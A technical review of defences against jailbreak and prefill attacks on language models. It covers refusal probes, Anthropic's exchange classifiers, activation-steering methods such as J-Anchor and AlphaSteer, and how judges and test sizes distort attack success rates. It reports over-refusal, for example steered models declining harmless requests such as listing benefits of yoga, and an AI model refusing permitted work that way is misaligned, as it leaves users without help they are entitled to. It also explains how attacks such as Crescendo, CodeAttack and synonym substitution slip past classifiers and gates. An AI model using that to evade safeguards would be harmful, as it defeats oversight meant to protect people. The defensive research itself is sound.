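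A badly chosen threshold could also cause false alarms, especially with repeated checks. If each check wrongly flags a harmless reply with probability f, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Yang and colleagues ran a check every 25 tokens and allowed up to 256 tokens on XSTest, which gives up to about ten checks per reply. If each check had a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless reply, and these errors were independent, ten checks would stop about 40% of harmless replies. The true share would be lower because errors tend to fall in the same replies, but a probe that looks accurate at each check can still stop many harmless replies.

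The probe missed more attacks on Gemma 4 than on Llama, and it also stopped more harmless replies. A low threshold could explain the false alarms, but it should also have caught more attacks. This suggests that the probe separated harmful from harmless text less well on Gemma 4, which changing the threshold would not fix.

The test set is a weaker explanation, because both studies used XSTest, so the choice of prompts can't explain why the rate was 0.4% for one Gemma model and perhaps 60% for another. The original rate also covers only the replies that the check stopped, whereas the retest's rate also includes the model's own refusals. Those refusals account for nearly all of Llama's 8.4% but only a small part of the other two figures.

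The lookahead version also did worse in the retest. WildGuard classified the replies to 38% to 48% of XSTest prompts as refusals for the three main models. Yang and colleagues searched for refusals with a broader list of phrases on harmless prompts than on harmful ones. That could produce more false alarms, so these rates may overstate what a provider would see with the original list. A provider considering either version would need to measure false alarms on its own model and traffic.

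### Testing whether a warning would fit

A model that has just given a harmful answer sometimes adds a warning that the activity is illegal. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) take this as evidence that the model recognises the harm while it writes. Their method, SafeProbing, tests for this recognition before the warning appears.

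At randomly chosen points, the software adds the words "Note that this is" to a copy of the reply. It then measures how strongly the model expects the phrase "illegal and unethical" to follow. If the phrase has n tokens, d₁ to dₙ, and c is everything before it, the score is

L = −(1/n) × Σᵢ log P(dᵢ | c, d₁, …, dᵢ₋₁)

A low score means the warning would fit. The software stops the reply if L falls below 2.0, meaning the model gives the phrase's tokens a typical probability above about 13.5%.

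In one of the paper's examples, the model replies to a request about identity theft. The score was 4.37 after the introduction, fell to between 0.07 and 0.23 during the harmful instructions, and rose to 5.29 after a closing remark about protecting people. A check made only at the end would have let the whole reply through. By comparison, the score after a step in a harmless arithmetic answer was 9.50.

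Checking only at the end generally did badly on Qwen2.5-7B. Against AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated method for writing jailbreak prompts, the share of safe replies was 26.7% with no defence, 28.8% with a check at the end, and 93.1% with checks at 5% of the generation steps. The timing mattered less on Mistral-7B, where a check at the end raised the share from 15.2% to 86.9% and checks during generation raised it to 98.8%.

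Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model on about 1,000 examples to separate harmful from harmless text more clearly. The copy only calculates the score, and the original model still writes the reply. The table gives Qwen's results, averaged over three kinds of jailbreak, and how many of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts it refused.

| Model that calculates the score | Threshold | Safe replies | XSTest refusals |
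|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 75.1% | 10 |
| Original | 1.5 | 84.7% | 15 |
| Original | 2.0 | 90.3% | 23 |
| Original | 2.5 | 93.1% | 38 |
| Fine-tuned copy | 2.0 | 93.1% | 18 |

The original model can be as safe as the fine-tuned copy, but it then refuses more than twice as often. The threshold also depends on the phrase used. During one set of attacks, the average score was 0.58 for "illegal and unethical" and 2.28 for "against the law", so a provider that changed the phrase would have to set a new threshold.

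The defence barely affected the quality of Qwen's ordinary replies. Checking at 5% of steps slowed generation by 12%, while checking at 20%, as in the main experiments, slowed it by 48%. Protection was only a few percentage points lower at the 5% setting in the reported tests, so that setting looks like the better choice for most services.

SafeProbing has no published test against prefills. It should work on them in principle, because its score depends on the text so far and not on who wrote it. The most relevant test used an attack that fills the prompt with invented exchanges separated by template markers. SafeProbing raised Mistral's share of safe replies under this attack from 3.3% to 100%. But a prefill gives the attacker much more control over the text that the score depends on. In the identity-theft example, one reassuring remark made the warning seem out of place, and an adaptive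 attacker could try to exploit that.

### Classifiers that read the request and the reply together

Anthropic has published results from real traffic for a system that combines a probe with a separate classifier. An earlier version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier to check the user's request and another that read only the reply as it was being written. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which Anthropic used to generate training examples.

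A classifier that read only the reply could miss harmful content. Attackers told the model to replace the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless ones, such as food flavourings, so the reply looked innocent to anyone who hadn't read the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with an exchange classifier, which reads both the request and the reply. It scores the request first, then scores the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes, using the request as context.

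The first exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the older pair, because a larger model had to read every reply. A cascade reduces the cost: a cheap first stage checks everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to the expensive second stage. If the first stage costs c₁, the second costs c₂, and a share e of traffic goes on to the second, the average cost is

c₁ + e × c₂

In one version, the first stage was a small model that used about a third as much compute as the second stage and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. With c₂ = 1, the average compute is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1, or about 0.43. The final version replaced the small model with a linear probe on the protected model's activations, which used almost no extra compute and passed on about 5.5% of traffic. This reduces the average to about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much, which matches the saving that Cunningham and colleagues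 report.

When the probe passes an exchange on to the classifier, the system combines their scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. This helps because the two tend to make different mistakes.

Training a probe for a reply in progress is awkward because each training label applies to a whole exchange. Two exchanges might share the same harmless beginning, after which only one becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared beginning, though nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give the loss at each token t the weight

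wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zₜ is the probe's raw score, averaged over the latest 16 tokens. If a reply had just two positions, with scores of −3 and 3, their weights would be about 0.002 and 0.998. The probe can then score the beginning as harmless at almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange is expensive. The averaging also stops a single odd token from ending a reply.

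The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability here is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| System | Computing cost, older pair = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
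| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system's main advance is using about a fortieth as much computation as the single exchange classifier, since refusal rates were already low. Anthropic measured a refusal rate of 0.05% in a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the live service, on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic ending on 1 January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues compare this rate with 0.38% for the system published in 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The final system also refused slightly more than the two systems developed between it and the older design.

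The refusal rate isn't comparable with the XSTest figures above. It covers all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons, and some of the refusals were presumably correct. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a biologist might be refused far more often than the average user.

Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system and two in 226,000 on the exchange classifier, too few to establish which is safer. A more impressive result is that no tester found a method that worked on all eight questions in an estimated 1,736 hours.

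Cunningham and colleagues don't report results for prefills separately, although Anthropic's API still accepts prefills for some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. An exchange classifier should be able to handle a prefill if the server includes it in the text to be checked, because the classifier then evaluates the harmful opening as part of the exchange. The system covers only the subjects in its written rules, so the version tested would not stop a prefill about fraud, for example.

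### When someone else controls the model

These checks run alongside the model, which is useful when a provider lets customers fine-tune it. After Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on ordinary instructions for 1,000 steps, their probe still stopped more than 99% of 100-token prefills. The refusal rate of a recovery-trained version of the model fell from 90% to 10% after 50 steps.

The probe was less reliable against jailbreak prompts after the same training. AutoDAN's success rate against the protected model rose from 2% to 44% of requests after 1,000 steps. A provider that offers fine-tuning would therefore need to retest the probe on each customer's version of the model, and perhaps retrain it.

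Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave these checks out, just as they can leave out any defence that runs outside the model. Zhang and colleagues accept this limit and recommend their method for servers that the operator controls.

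## Strengthening refusal signals inside the model

Some defences change the model's activations as it writes so that it goes back to refusing, whereas a check during generation can only stop the reply. Kwon reversed most attacks on a small model by adding the activations that accompany its normal refusals. These defences are hard to apply without also affecting the model's replies to harmless requests.

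### Why a fixed push also affects harmless requests

The simplest form of activation steering adds the same vector at every token:

a′ = a + λr

Here a is the activation at one token, r is a refusal vector and λ sets the strength. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed r as the difference between the average activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Adding this vector at one layer made 13 open chat models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma-7B, for example, declined to list three physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

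An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that, measured along r, harmless requests average 0, harmful ones average 4, and the model refuses anything above 2. A prefill lowers a harmful request to 1. Adding 2 raises it to 3, so the model refuses again. But the formula adds the same amount whatever the user asked, so the harmless average also rises to 2, and the model now refuses about half of harmless requests.

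In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested a fixed refusal vector on Llama-3.1-8B. It stopped every attempt with seven kinds of jailbreak, but it also reduced the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered from 92.4% to 4.0%.

Choosing a different vector doesn't seem to help. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 vectors from different reasons for not answering, such as hate speech, missing information and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction. Yet pushing harder along any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. The choice of vector mainly affected how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing details.

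The effect of adding a vector depends on which tokens it is added to. Kwon added a harmfulness vector to Qwen2.5-1.5B under a prefill attack. When the vector was added at every token, including those in the prompt, the model refused 58% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones. When it was added only to the reply, the model refused 48% and 12%. Adding the vector to the prompt makes the model represent harmless requests as harmful, which adding it only to the reply avoids.

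Even in the reply, only a narrow range of strengths was useful. Halving the strength restored no refusals, raising it by half increased the two rates to 74% and 28%, and doubling it made the model's text break down.

### Making the push depend on the request

Conditional activation steering (CAST), described in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024), uses a second vector to control when to add the refusal vector. This condition vector captures how harmful prompts differ from harmless ones, and the software adds the refusal vector only if the current activation lines up with it closely enough to pass a threshold. With CAST, the open model Hermes 2 Pro refused 83.3% of harmful prompts, up from 19.3%, while its refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%.

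AlphaSteer replaces the switch with a matrix calculation:

a′ = a + λDPa

The matrix P reduces the activations of harmless prompts to almost nothing, and D turns what remains into the refusal vector r. Suppose activations had two numbers and harmless ones looked like (3, 0). P could then set the first number to zero, so a harmless activation would become (0, 0) and get no push towards refusal. A harmful activation such as (3, 2) would become (0, 2), which D converts into r. Real activations don't separate this neatly, so P only approximates this.

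Against the same seven jailbreaks, AlphaSteer raised the share of attacks that Llama-3.1-8B withstood from 48.0% to 91.9%, and the model still answered 91.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts. When Sheng and colleagues also tested CAST, all three of their models scored 0% on two sets of mathematics problems, apparently because the switch treated the problems as harmful. They probably set the switch poorly, since Yang and colleagues later found that four models using CAST stayed within eight percentage points of their normal scores on similar problems.

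Neither method's original tests included a prefill attack. The next two defences were designed for text at the start of the reply.

### Head Competition Steering

Deng and colleagues built Head Competition Steering from the safety and continuation heads that they had identified with relocated requests. For every token of the reply, the software runs the model three times on the same text. The base pass is normal, the safety pass multiplies the outputs of the safety heads by three, and the continuation pass does the same to the continuation heads. Each pass produces logits for the next token, and the software combines them:

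z = z_base + α(z_safety − z_cont)

It then picks the token with the highest combined score. The difference in brackets is large for tokens that the safety heads make more likely and the continuation heads make less likely. Here is an invented example with two candidate tokens and α = 2.

| Next token | Base pass | Safety pass | Continuation pass | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begins a refusal | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
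| Continues the answer | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 |

In the base pass, the continuing token is about seven times as likely as the refusing one. After the combination, the refusing token is about 20 times as likely as the continuing one. If the two altered passes agreed, the bracketed term would be zero and the model would behave normally.

Running the model three times per token roughly triples the computation, so Deng and colleagues also trained an ordinary model to imitate the steered one, a technique called distillation. They collected the steered model's replies to AdvBench requests, then trained a small set of added weights to reduce

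(1/n) × Σₜ D(p_student ‖ p_teacher)

over the n tokens of each reply, with D the KL divergence. The student learns the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, and afterwards needs only one pass.

The table compares both versions with ordinary fine-tuning and with a control that applies the same formula to randomly chosen heads. The attacks are relocated requests from JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that software can check, such as a word limit.

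| Model and defence | ASR, JailbreakBench | ASR, MaliciousInstruct | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, none | 26% | 58% | 47.1% | 31.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 8% | 10% | 44.2% | 26.3% |
| Steering, random heads | 24% | 53% | 47.1% | 28.8% |
| Steering, chosen heads | 11% | 10% | 48.1% | 29.8% |
| Distilled | 9% | 12% | 47.7% | 31.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, none | 36% | 68% | 74.1% | 72.5% |
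| Fine-tuning | 18% | 11% | 70.6% | 59.2% |
| Steering, random heads | 30% | 67% | 74.0% | 65.1% |
| Steering, chosen heads | 9% | 7% | 71.8% | 61.6% |
| Distilled | 8% | 5% | 74.1% | 71.9% |

On the Llama model, ordinary fine-tuning reduced attacks about as much as steering did, but the distilled model had the advantage of keeping its general abilities. On Qwen, steering lowered the IFEval score by almost 11 points, but steering random heads lowered it by more than seven, so most of the loss seems to come from combining the three passes rather than from the choice of heads. Distillation removed nearly all of the loss. Deng and colleagues suggest that the student avoids the instability of intervening at every token.

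Part of the student's advantage over fine-tuning may instead come from the training target. A teacher built from the same model keeps much of that model's usual style, while ordinary refusal examples may not. Distilling a version of the model steered with random heads would help distinguish the two explanations.

The attack success rates are probably a little low, because Deng and colleagues compared values of α on the same two test sets that the table reports, then chose 3 for Llama and 2 for Qwen. A higher α isn't always safer. Raising it from 2 to 4 increased Qwen's attack success rate from 9% to 18% on JailbreakBench and from 7% to 18% on MaliciousInstruct.

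The evidence covers only two seven-billion-parameter models and replies of 32 tokens. A model that refused for 32 tokens and then returned to the harmful answer would count as safe. The attack supplies only a short opening, so the results provide little evidence about deep prefills. The student trained only on harmful requests, which could encourage over-refusal, and neither MMLU nor IFEval measures that.

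### How J-Anchor works

A push of fixed strength works better against some openings than others. At the same strength, Kwon's push restored the refusal rate to 86% after a one-word opening, but to only 6–12% after a longer one that promised a detailed guide. Yang and colleagues' proposed defence, J-Anchor, measures the refusal signal at each token and adjusts the push accordingly.

It measures that signal with the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Researchers build the lens by calculating how a small change in a middle layer would alter the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and averaging the result over ordinary text. Because the final layer's activations translate directly into scores for words, the lens shows which words a change in the middle layer would tend to make more likely, now or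 later in the text.

J-Anchor uses the lens in reverse. It starts from a list of refusal words, such as "sorry" and "unable", and finds the directions in the middle layers that favour them. For each word, the direction is

Jᵀ(e − ē)

where J is the average Jacobian, e is the word's vector in the final layer and ē is the average vector over all words. Because many of these directions overlap, the software condenses them into a few axes. A similar list, with words such as "illegal" and "dangerous", gives one harmfulness axis. The software scores each activation along each axis in standard deviations from the average for 500 harmless conversations, with separate averages for the header and the reply.

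The defence first takes a reading, called the anchor, at the assistant header, where the prefill can't alter the scores. At each of three layers, it takes the larger of the main refusal score and the harmfulness score, then averages the three results. If the average is 0.75 or less, the defence stays off for the whole reply.

Otherwise, the software sets a target for each refusal axis:

z* = ρ × max(anchor refusal score, anchor harmfulness score)

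The constant ρ is 2 for Gemma 4 and 3 for the other models. Including the harmfulness score makes the target high even for a request that the model recognises as harmful but has little tendency to refuse.

As the model then processes the prefill and writes its own text, the software adds whatever is missing:

a ← a + ‖a‖ × Σᵢ σᵢ × max(0, z*ᵢ − zᵢ) × uᵢ

Here ‖a‖ is the length of the activation, uᵢ is one refusal axis, zᵢ is the current score on it, z*ᵢ is its target and σᵢ converts standard deviations back into the units of the activation. The software does not push along an axis that has reached its target. Once the model is writing its own text, the software pushes along an axis only if the score has also fallen below that axis's anchor.

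With a single axis, ρ = 2, an anchor refusal score of 1.0 and an anchor harmfulness score of 1.5, the target is 3.0. If the refusal score partway through the prefill is 0.4, the shortfall is 2.6, and with σ = 0.01 the software adds a push equal to 2.6% of the activation's length. If the score is 1.2 after the model starts writing, the software adds nothing, because the score is above the anchor of 1.0. If the score then falls to 0.7, the software adds a push of 2.3%.

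J-Anchor's target for the refusal score is far above what the model lost. Yang and colleagues describe the method as restoring lost refusal, but it is closer to adding a strong refusal signal, in an amount that depends on the request and the current signal. At one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness score at the header averaged 3.80 for requests whose attacks succeeded, which implies an average target of at least 11.4. In attacks that the undefended model resisted, the refusal score at the start of the prefill averaged only 2.16.

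### Results under short and long prefills

Yang and colleagues compared J-Anchor with CAST, AlphaSteer and a fixed refusal vector. The short prefill was the same cooperative opening for every request, and the long one was the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer. The table gives attack success rates on 313 requests from StrongREJECT.

| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B, short | Llama-3.1-8B, long | Gemma-4-E4B, short | Gemma-4-E4B, long | Qwen3.5-4B, short | Qwen3.5-4B, long |
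|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% | 90.4% | 82.7% | 92.3% | 77.3% | 91.7% |
| Fixed vector | 42.8% | 87.5% | 85.6% | 93.9% | 82.8% | 91.1% |
| CAST | 53.4% | 86.9% | 59.1% | 77.6% | 74.1% | 89.5% |
| AlphaSteer | 20.5% | 89.8% | 83.1% | 93.6% | 56.9% | 85.6% |
| J-Anchor | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

J-Anchor also did well on AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. Across all three test sets and these three models, the highest attack success rate was 3.8% with the short prefill and 2.5% with the long one. J-Anchor was weaker on Qwen3-8B, where 11.5% of the StrongREJECT attacks with long prefills succeeded.

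The older methods helped somewhat against the short prefill and hardly at all against the long one. Mitra had argued that CAST and AlphaSteer miss prefills because the activations can resemble those of harmless requests. That can't be the whole explanation, because the fixed vector steers every request regardless of its activations, and it failed too. Its steering must have been too weak, or of the wrong kind, to overcome the prefill.

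The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods. Yang and colleagues ran the fixed vector at half its standard strength because full strength caused too many refusals. They also had to adapt AlphaSteer's settings for every model in the table except Llama-3.1-8B, the only one with published settings. The Llama result is therefore the fairest test of AlphaSteer, which cut the success of short prefills on that model by more than two thirds but did nothing against long ones.

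The next table shows how often each model refused the 250 harmless XSTest prompts, with no prefill.

| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 12.0% | 6.0% |
| Fixed vector | 60.8% | 80.0% | 27.6% |
| CAST | 6.8% | 16.8% | 6.4% |
| AlphaSteer | 8.0% | 17.6% | 46.0% |
| J-Anchor | 7.6% | 16.0% | 6.4% |

On OKTest, another set of harmless prompts that tend to provoke refusals, J-Anchor raised the refusal rate from 22.0% to 23.3% for Llama, from 22.7% to 26.7% for Gemma and from 11.7% to 17.0% for Qwen3.5.

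Those figures come from the WildGuard classifier. Gemma's results look worse with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge. By that measure, J-Anchor raised Gemma's refusals from 9.2% to 15.6% on XSTest and from 3.0% to 11.7% on OKTest. Any-Depth Alignment's probe also led to slightly fewer XSTest refusals than J-Anchor on all four models under this judge, the reverse of the WildGuard result. J-Anchor has little effect on how often Llama refuses harmless requests, but it makes Gemma refuse enough of them that users would notice.

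In all these tests, the software picked the most likely token at every step. Most chat services sample tokens instead, which can weaken steering. When Kwon switched to sampling at a common setting, the share of refusals restored by a harmfulness vector fell from 50% to 21%. J-Anchor may weaken less under sampling because it can correct itself if the refusal signal drops, but this needs testing.

### Which parts of J-Anchor matter

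Any large disturbance might stop a model from continuing a harmful answer. To test this, Yang and colleagues kept J-Anchor's on-off decision and correction rule but used random directions. They also tried a simpler refusal direction, calculated at the header as the difference between average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Each cell gives the attack success rate on StrongREJECT, first with the short prefill and then with the long one.

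| Model | No defence | Random directions | Difference of averages | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2% / 90.4% | 49.5% / 80.5% | 1.3% / 4.5% | 1.0% / 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 82.7% / 92.3% | 0.3% / 0.3% | 0.0% / 1.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3% / 91.7% | 45.4% / 59.1% | 1.0% / 3.2% | 0.3% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.7% / 90.7% | 34.5% / 53.0% | 4.8% / 17.9% | 3.8% / 11.5% |

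On Gemma 4, random directions worked almost as well as refusal directions, so J-Anchor's success on that model is not evidence that it restores a refusal signal. Kwon found a similar effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where replacing the activations at the start of the reply with average activations from harmless prompts brought refusal back to 100%. The replacement activations carried no information about harm, so they must have worked by disrupting the prefill's influence. The random directions may also have made Gemma write nonsense, which a judge of harmfulness would count as a failed attack.

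On the other three models, a third to a half of the short attacks still succeeded when random directions were used, and more of the long ones did. Yang and colleagues conclude that the direction matters, and describe the random pushes as equal in size to the real ones. But each random direction had its own anchor, and therefore its own target, so the random pushes may have been smaller. A control with pushes of exactly the same size would settle whether the direction matters.

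The plainer version performed almost as well as the full method, except against long prefills on Qwen3-8B. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from setting a target for each request and correcting towards it at every token. However, the plainer version's settings were tuned on the test attacks, which gave it an advantage. The lens version finds its directions without harmful examples, though Yang and colleagues still used 420 harmful prompts to choose the layers for the on-off decision.

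They also removed or changed other parts of the method on Qwen3.5-4B. The attack column covers StrongREJECT with 500-token prefills.

| Version | Attack success | XSTest refusals | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.0% | 6.4% | 87% |
| Always on | 0.3% | 8.8% | 43% |
| Same target for every request | 0.3% | 42.0% | 87% |
| Correction during the prefill only | 18.2% | 6.4% | 87% |
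| Correction during the model's own text only | 4.8% | 8.4% | 87% |
| Target ignores harmfulness | 20.8% | 8.0% | 87% |

Without the gate, which decides whether the defence acts, accuracy on the MATH500 problems fell from 87% to 43%. On Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 55% to 23%. Every version with the gate scored exactly 87%, most likely because the gate kept the defence off for these problems. These scores show that the gate treats mathematics as harmless, but not that the defence does little harm to accuracy when it is on.

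Setting a separate target for each request protects harmless prompts that sound alarming. Some of these prompts pass the gate, and a uniform target would push them toward refusal as strongly as it pushes harmful requests. The harmfulness score provides most of the remaining protection, especially on Llama, where removing it raised attack success from 0.3% to 44.4%.

### Requests that never registered as harmful

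J-Anchor does nothing if the model shows little sign of harmfulness or refusal at the header. This is rarely a problem for plainly worded requests. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-4B, the gate opened for all 100 of the original StrongREJECT requests. But an attacker can disguise the request as well as supply a prefill.

Yang and colleagues tried three automated methods for rewriting or extending prompts, each combined with a 500-token prefill. The gate opened for 89–99% of the resulting prompts, and attack success fell from 84–92% to 4–12%. The attacks were optimised against the undefended model, so an attacker who tried to keep the gate closed might do better.

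One of those methods, PAIR, succeeded more often against J-Anchor without a prefill (21% of the time) than with the long prefill (12%). The correction rule may explain this, because its stronger stage runs only during a prefill. In that stage, the software pushes every refusal axis up to its target, but in the model's own text it acts only when a score drops below the anchor.

Crescendo, an attack that starts with innocent questions and works towards a harmful one over several turns, exposed the gate's weakness more clearly. When the researchers followed each conversation with a 500-token prefill, J-Anchor cut the success rate from 89% to 14%. The gate opened at some point in 84 of the 100 conversations, and only one of those ended in a harmful reply. It never opened in the other 16, and 13 of those ended in a harmful reply, so nearly all the failures occurred because the gate did not detect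 the request.

Once the gate opens, it stays open for the rest of the conversation. This helps against Crescendo, but it could make the model overcautious if a user asks one alarming question and then moves on to ordinary work. The tests with harmless prompts used single requests, so they would not reveal this.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a disguise can keep both signals low. In Llama-3.1-8B, successful role-play prompts suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high, and successful PAIR prompts did the opposite. J-Anchor's gate uses the larger of the two signals, so it should catch both kinds of attack. CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code, suppressed both signals, and its prompts looked much like harmless ones. The gate would probably stay closed for them, although the two papers measure the signals somewhat differently.

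The harmfulness signal returned while the model was writing its harmful answers, strongly for the role-play and PAIR attacks and moderately for CodeAttack. A defence could therefore measure the signal again during the reply and intervene partway through. It would still need to strengthen the refusal signal, because that signal also returned in the role-play and PAIR attacks and the model continued its harmful answers anyway.

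Chua and colleagues put the remedy into the weights. HARC trains a model to show both signals on harmful requests, using a loss that penalises either one for falling below a margin m:

max(0, m − harmfulness) + max(0, m − refusal)

With m = 0.5, a harmfulness signal of 0.6 and a refusal signal of 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.4, so training raises the refusal signal. Training also applies the same loss to the average over the first 32 tokens of the reply, in case the harmfulness signal appears only during the reply. For harmless requests, training lowers both signals.

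HARC reduced the average success of four jailbreak methods on Llama-3.1-8B to a little over a fifth of its original level. All four work through the user's messages, so the result doesn't show whether the training would also stop a prefill. The 32-token window is another reason to doubt that it would stop deep prefills, where the model's own text begins hundreds of tokens into the reply.

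## What the measurements show about safety and helpfulness

Nearly every defence described so far has at least one test in which few attacks succeed. Those attack success rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the order changes with the test. An extra comparison by Yang and colleagues shows this. They compared J-Anchor with Qi and colleagues' recovery training and with Circuit Breakers, a 2024 method that trains a model to disrupt its own internal activity when it starts producing harmful text. All three faced the same StrongREJECT requests, and the same classifier judged the replies.

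| Model and test | Recovery training | Circuit Breakers | J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ASR with short prefill | 0.3% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ASR with 500-token prefill | 60.1% | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest refusals | 10.0% | 8.8% | 7.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OKTest refusals | 20.7% | 24.7% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, ASR with short prefill | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, ASR with 500-token prefill | 6.7% | 4.2% | 0.0% |
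| Qwen3.5-4B, XSTest refusals | 9.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, OKTest refusals | 10.3% | 29.0% | 17.0% |

Testing only with short prefills and OKTest would favour recovery training, while testing only with long prefills and XSTest would favour J-Anchor. The model also matters, since nine times as many long prefills succeeded against recovery training on Llama as on Qwen.

How well a defence works also depends on the type of attack. Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further to resist prefills, which sharply reduced the success of prefills of 25 to 100 tokens. The same training helped much less when they inserted the harmful text at a random point in the reply. Training against insertions gave the best protection from insertions and was also competitive against prefills.

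### What counts as a successful attack

Separate studies differ in their judges too. The table compares how four of them score a reply that follows a prefill.

| Study | Judge | New text it scores | Attempts per request | Does the judge see the prefill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Search for refusal phrases | 50 tokens | 1 | No |
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-4, success or failure | 32 tokens | 1 | Not specified |
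| Yang and colleagues | Harm classifier, yes or no | Up to 512 tokens | 1 | No |
| Struppek and colleagues | Two guard models, one with a graded score | Up to 4,096 tokens | Up to 115 | No |

Different measures can judge the same reply differently. Suppose that after a harmful prefill, a model writes 60 more tokens of usable instructions, then refuses to continue. The phrase search finds no refusal in the first 50 tokens, so it counts the defence as a failure. GPT-4, which reads only 32 tokens, would probably give the same result. Yang and colleagues' classifier reads the whole reply. Its rules count harmful content even when a warning follows, but exclude very short or vague content, so it could go either way. Struppek and colleagues' graded judge scores helpfulness from 0 to 5, and only a 4 or 5 counts as a successful attack. Two sentences of instructions might score a 2, which would count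 as a failed attack.

Five hundred tokens of harmful prefill would look like a harmful reply even if the model then refused at once, which is a good reason to hide the prefill from the judge. But hiding it can make a harmful reply look harmless, because a continuation may mean little by itself. If the prefill is "The answer is (" and the model adds "C", a judge who sees only the letter can't tell what the model has answered. Similarly, the fourth step of a dangerous procedure may look harmless without the first three.

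Gautam and colleagues have GPT-4o-mini label each reply with a single word, "refused" or "complied", so their scheme has no label for garbled or irrelevant replies. They also trained Gemma-3-27B to stay calm after a user repeatedly rejects its answers, then tested it on harmful requests. The main text reports that attack success rose from 0.49 to 0.87, but an appendix gives the same two numbers as the refusal rate and describes the change as a safety improvement. One of the labels must be wrong, so these figures don't show whether the training made the model safer or more dangerous.

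Even a carefully labelled score depends on the judge. Yang and colleagues used two judges to score Qwen3-8B with J-Anchor and a 500-token prefill. Switching to the second, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, lowered measured attack success on StrongREJECT from 11.5% to 4.5% but raised it on HarmBench from 2.5% to 9.4%. The choice of judge therefore changes which set of requests appears harder to defend against.

The two judges disagreed more about refusals of harmless prompts. The undefended Llama-3.1-8B refused 22.0% of OKTest prompts according to WildGuard and 1.0% according to DeepSeek. Yang and colleagues told DeepSeek to count any genuine attempt to help as a non-refusal, which probably makes it lenient towards partial answers. Because the choice of judge changes the baseline by 21 points, a difference of one or two points between defences means little.

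The number of attempts can matter more than any of this. Successes add up over repeated attempts, as false alarms do over repeated checks. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 4.9% after five attempts and 69% after 115. The true figure would be lower because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Even so, a defence with an ASR of 1% in a single-attempt test could still look weak in Struppek and colleagues' 115-attempt test.

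Struppek and colleagues use a good baseline, also sending each request 115 times without a prefill. Under these conditions, a 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of requests. Comparing 115 prefilled attempts with one ordinary attempt would therefore have attributed to the prefill much of the effect of repeated attempts.

### What a small test can rule out

A result of 0% has to come with the number of tests. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence:

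p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Requests with no successful attack | Highest plausible ASR | Where a test of this size appears |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | Gautam and colleagues |
| 100 | 3.0% | Deng and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues' AdvBench set |
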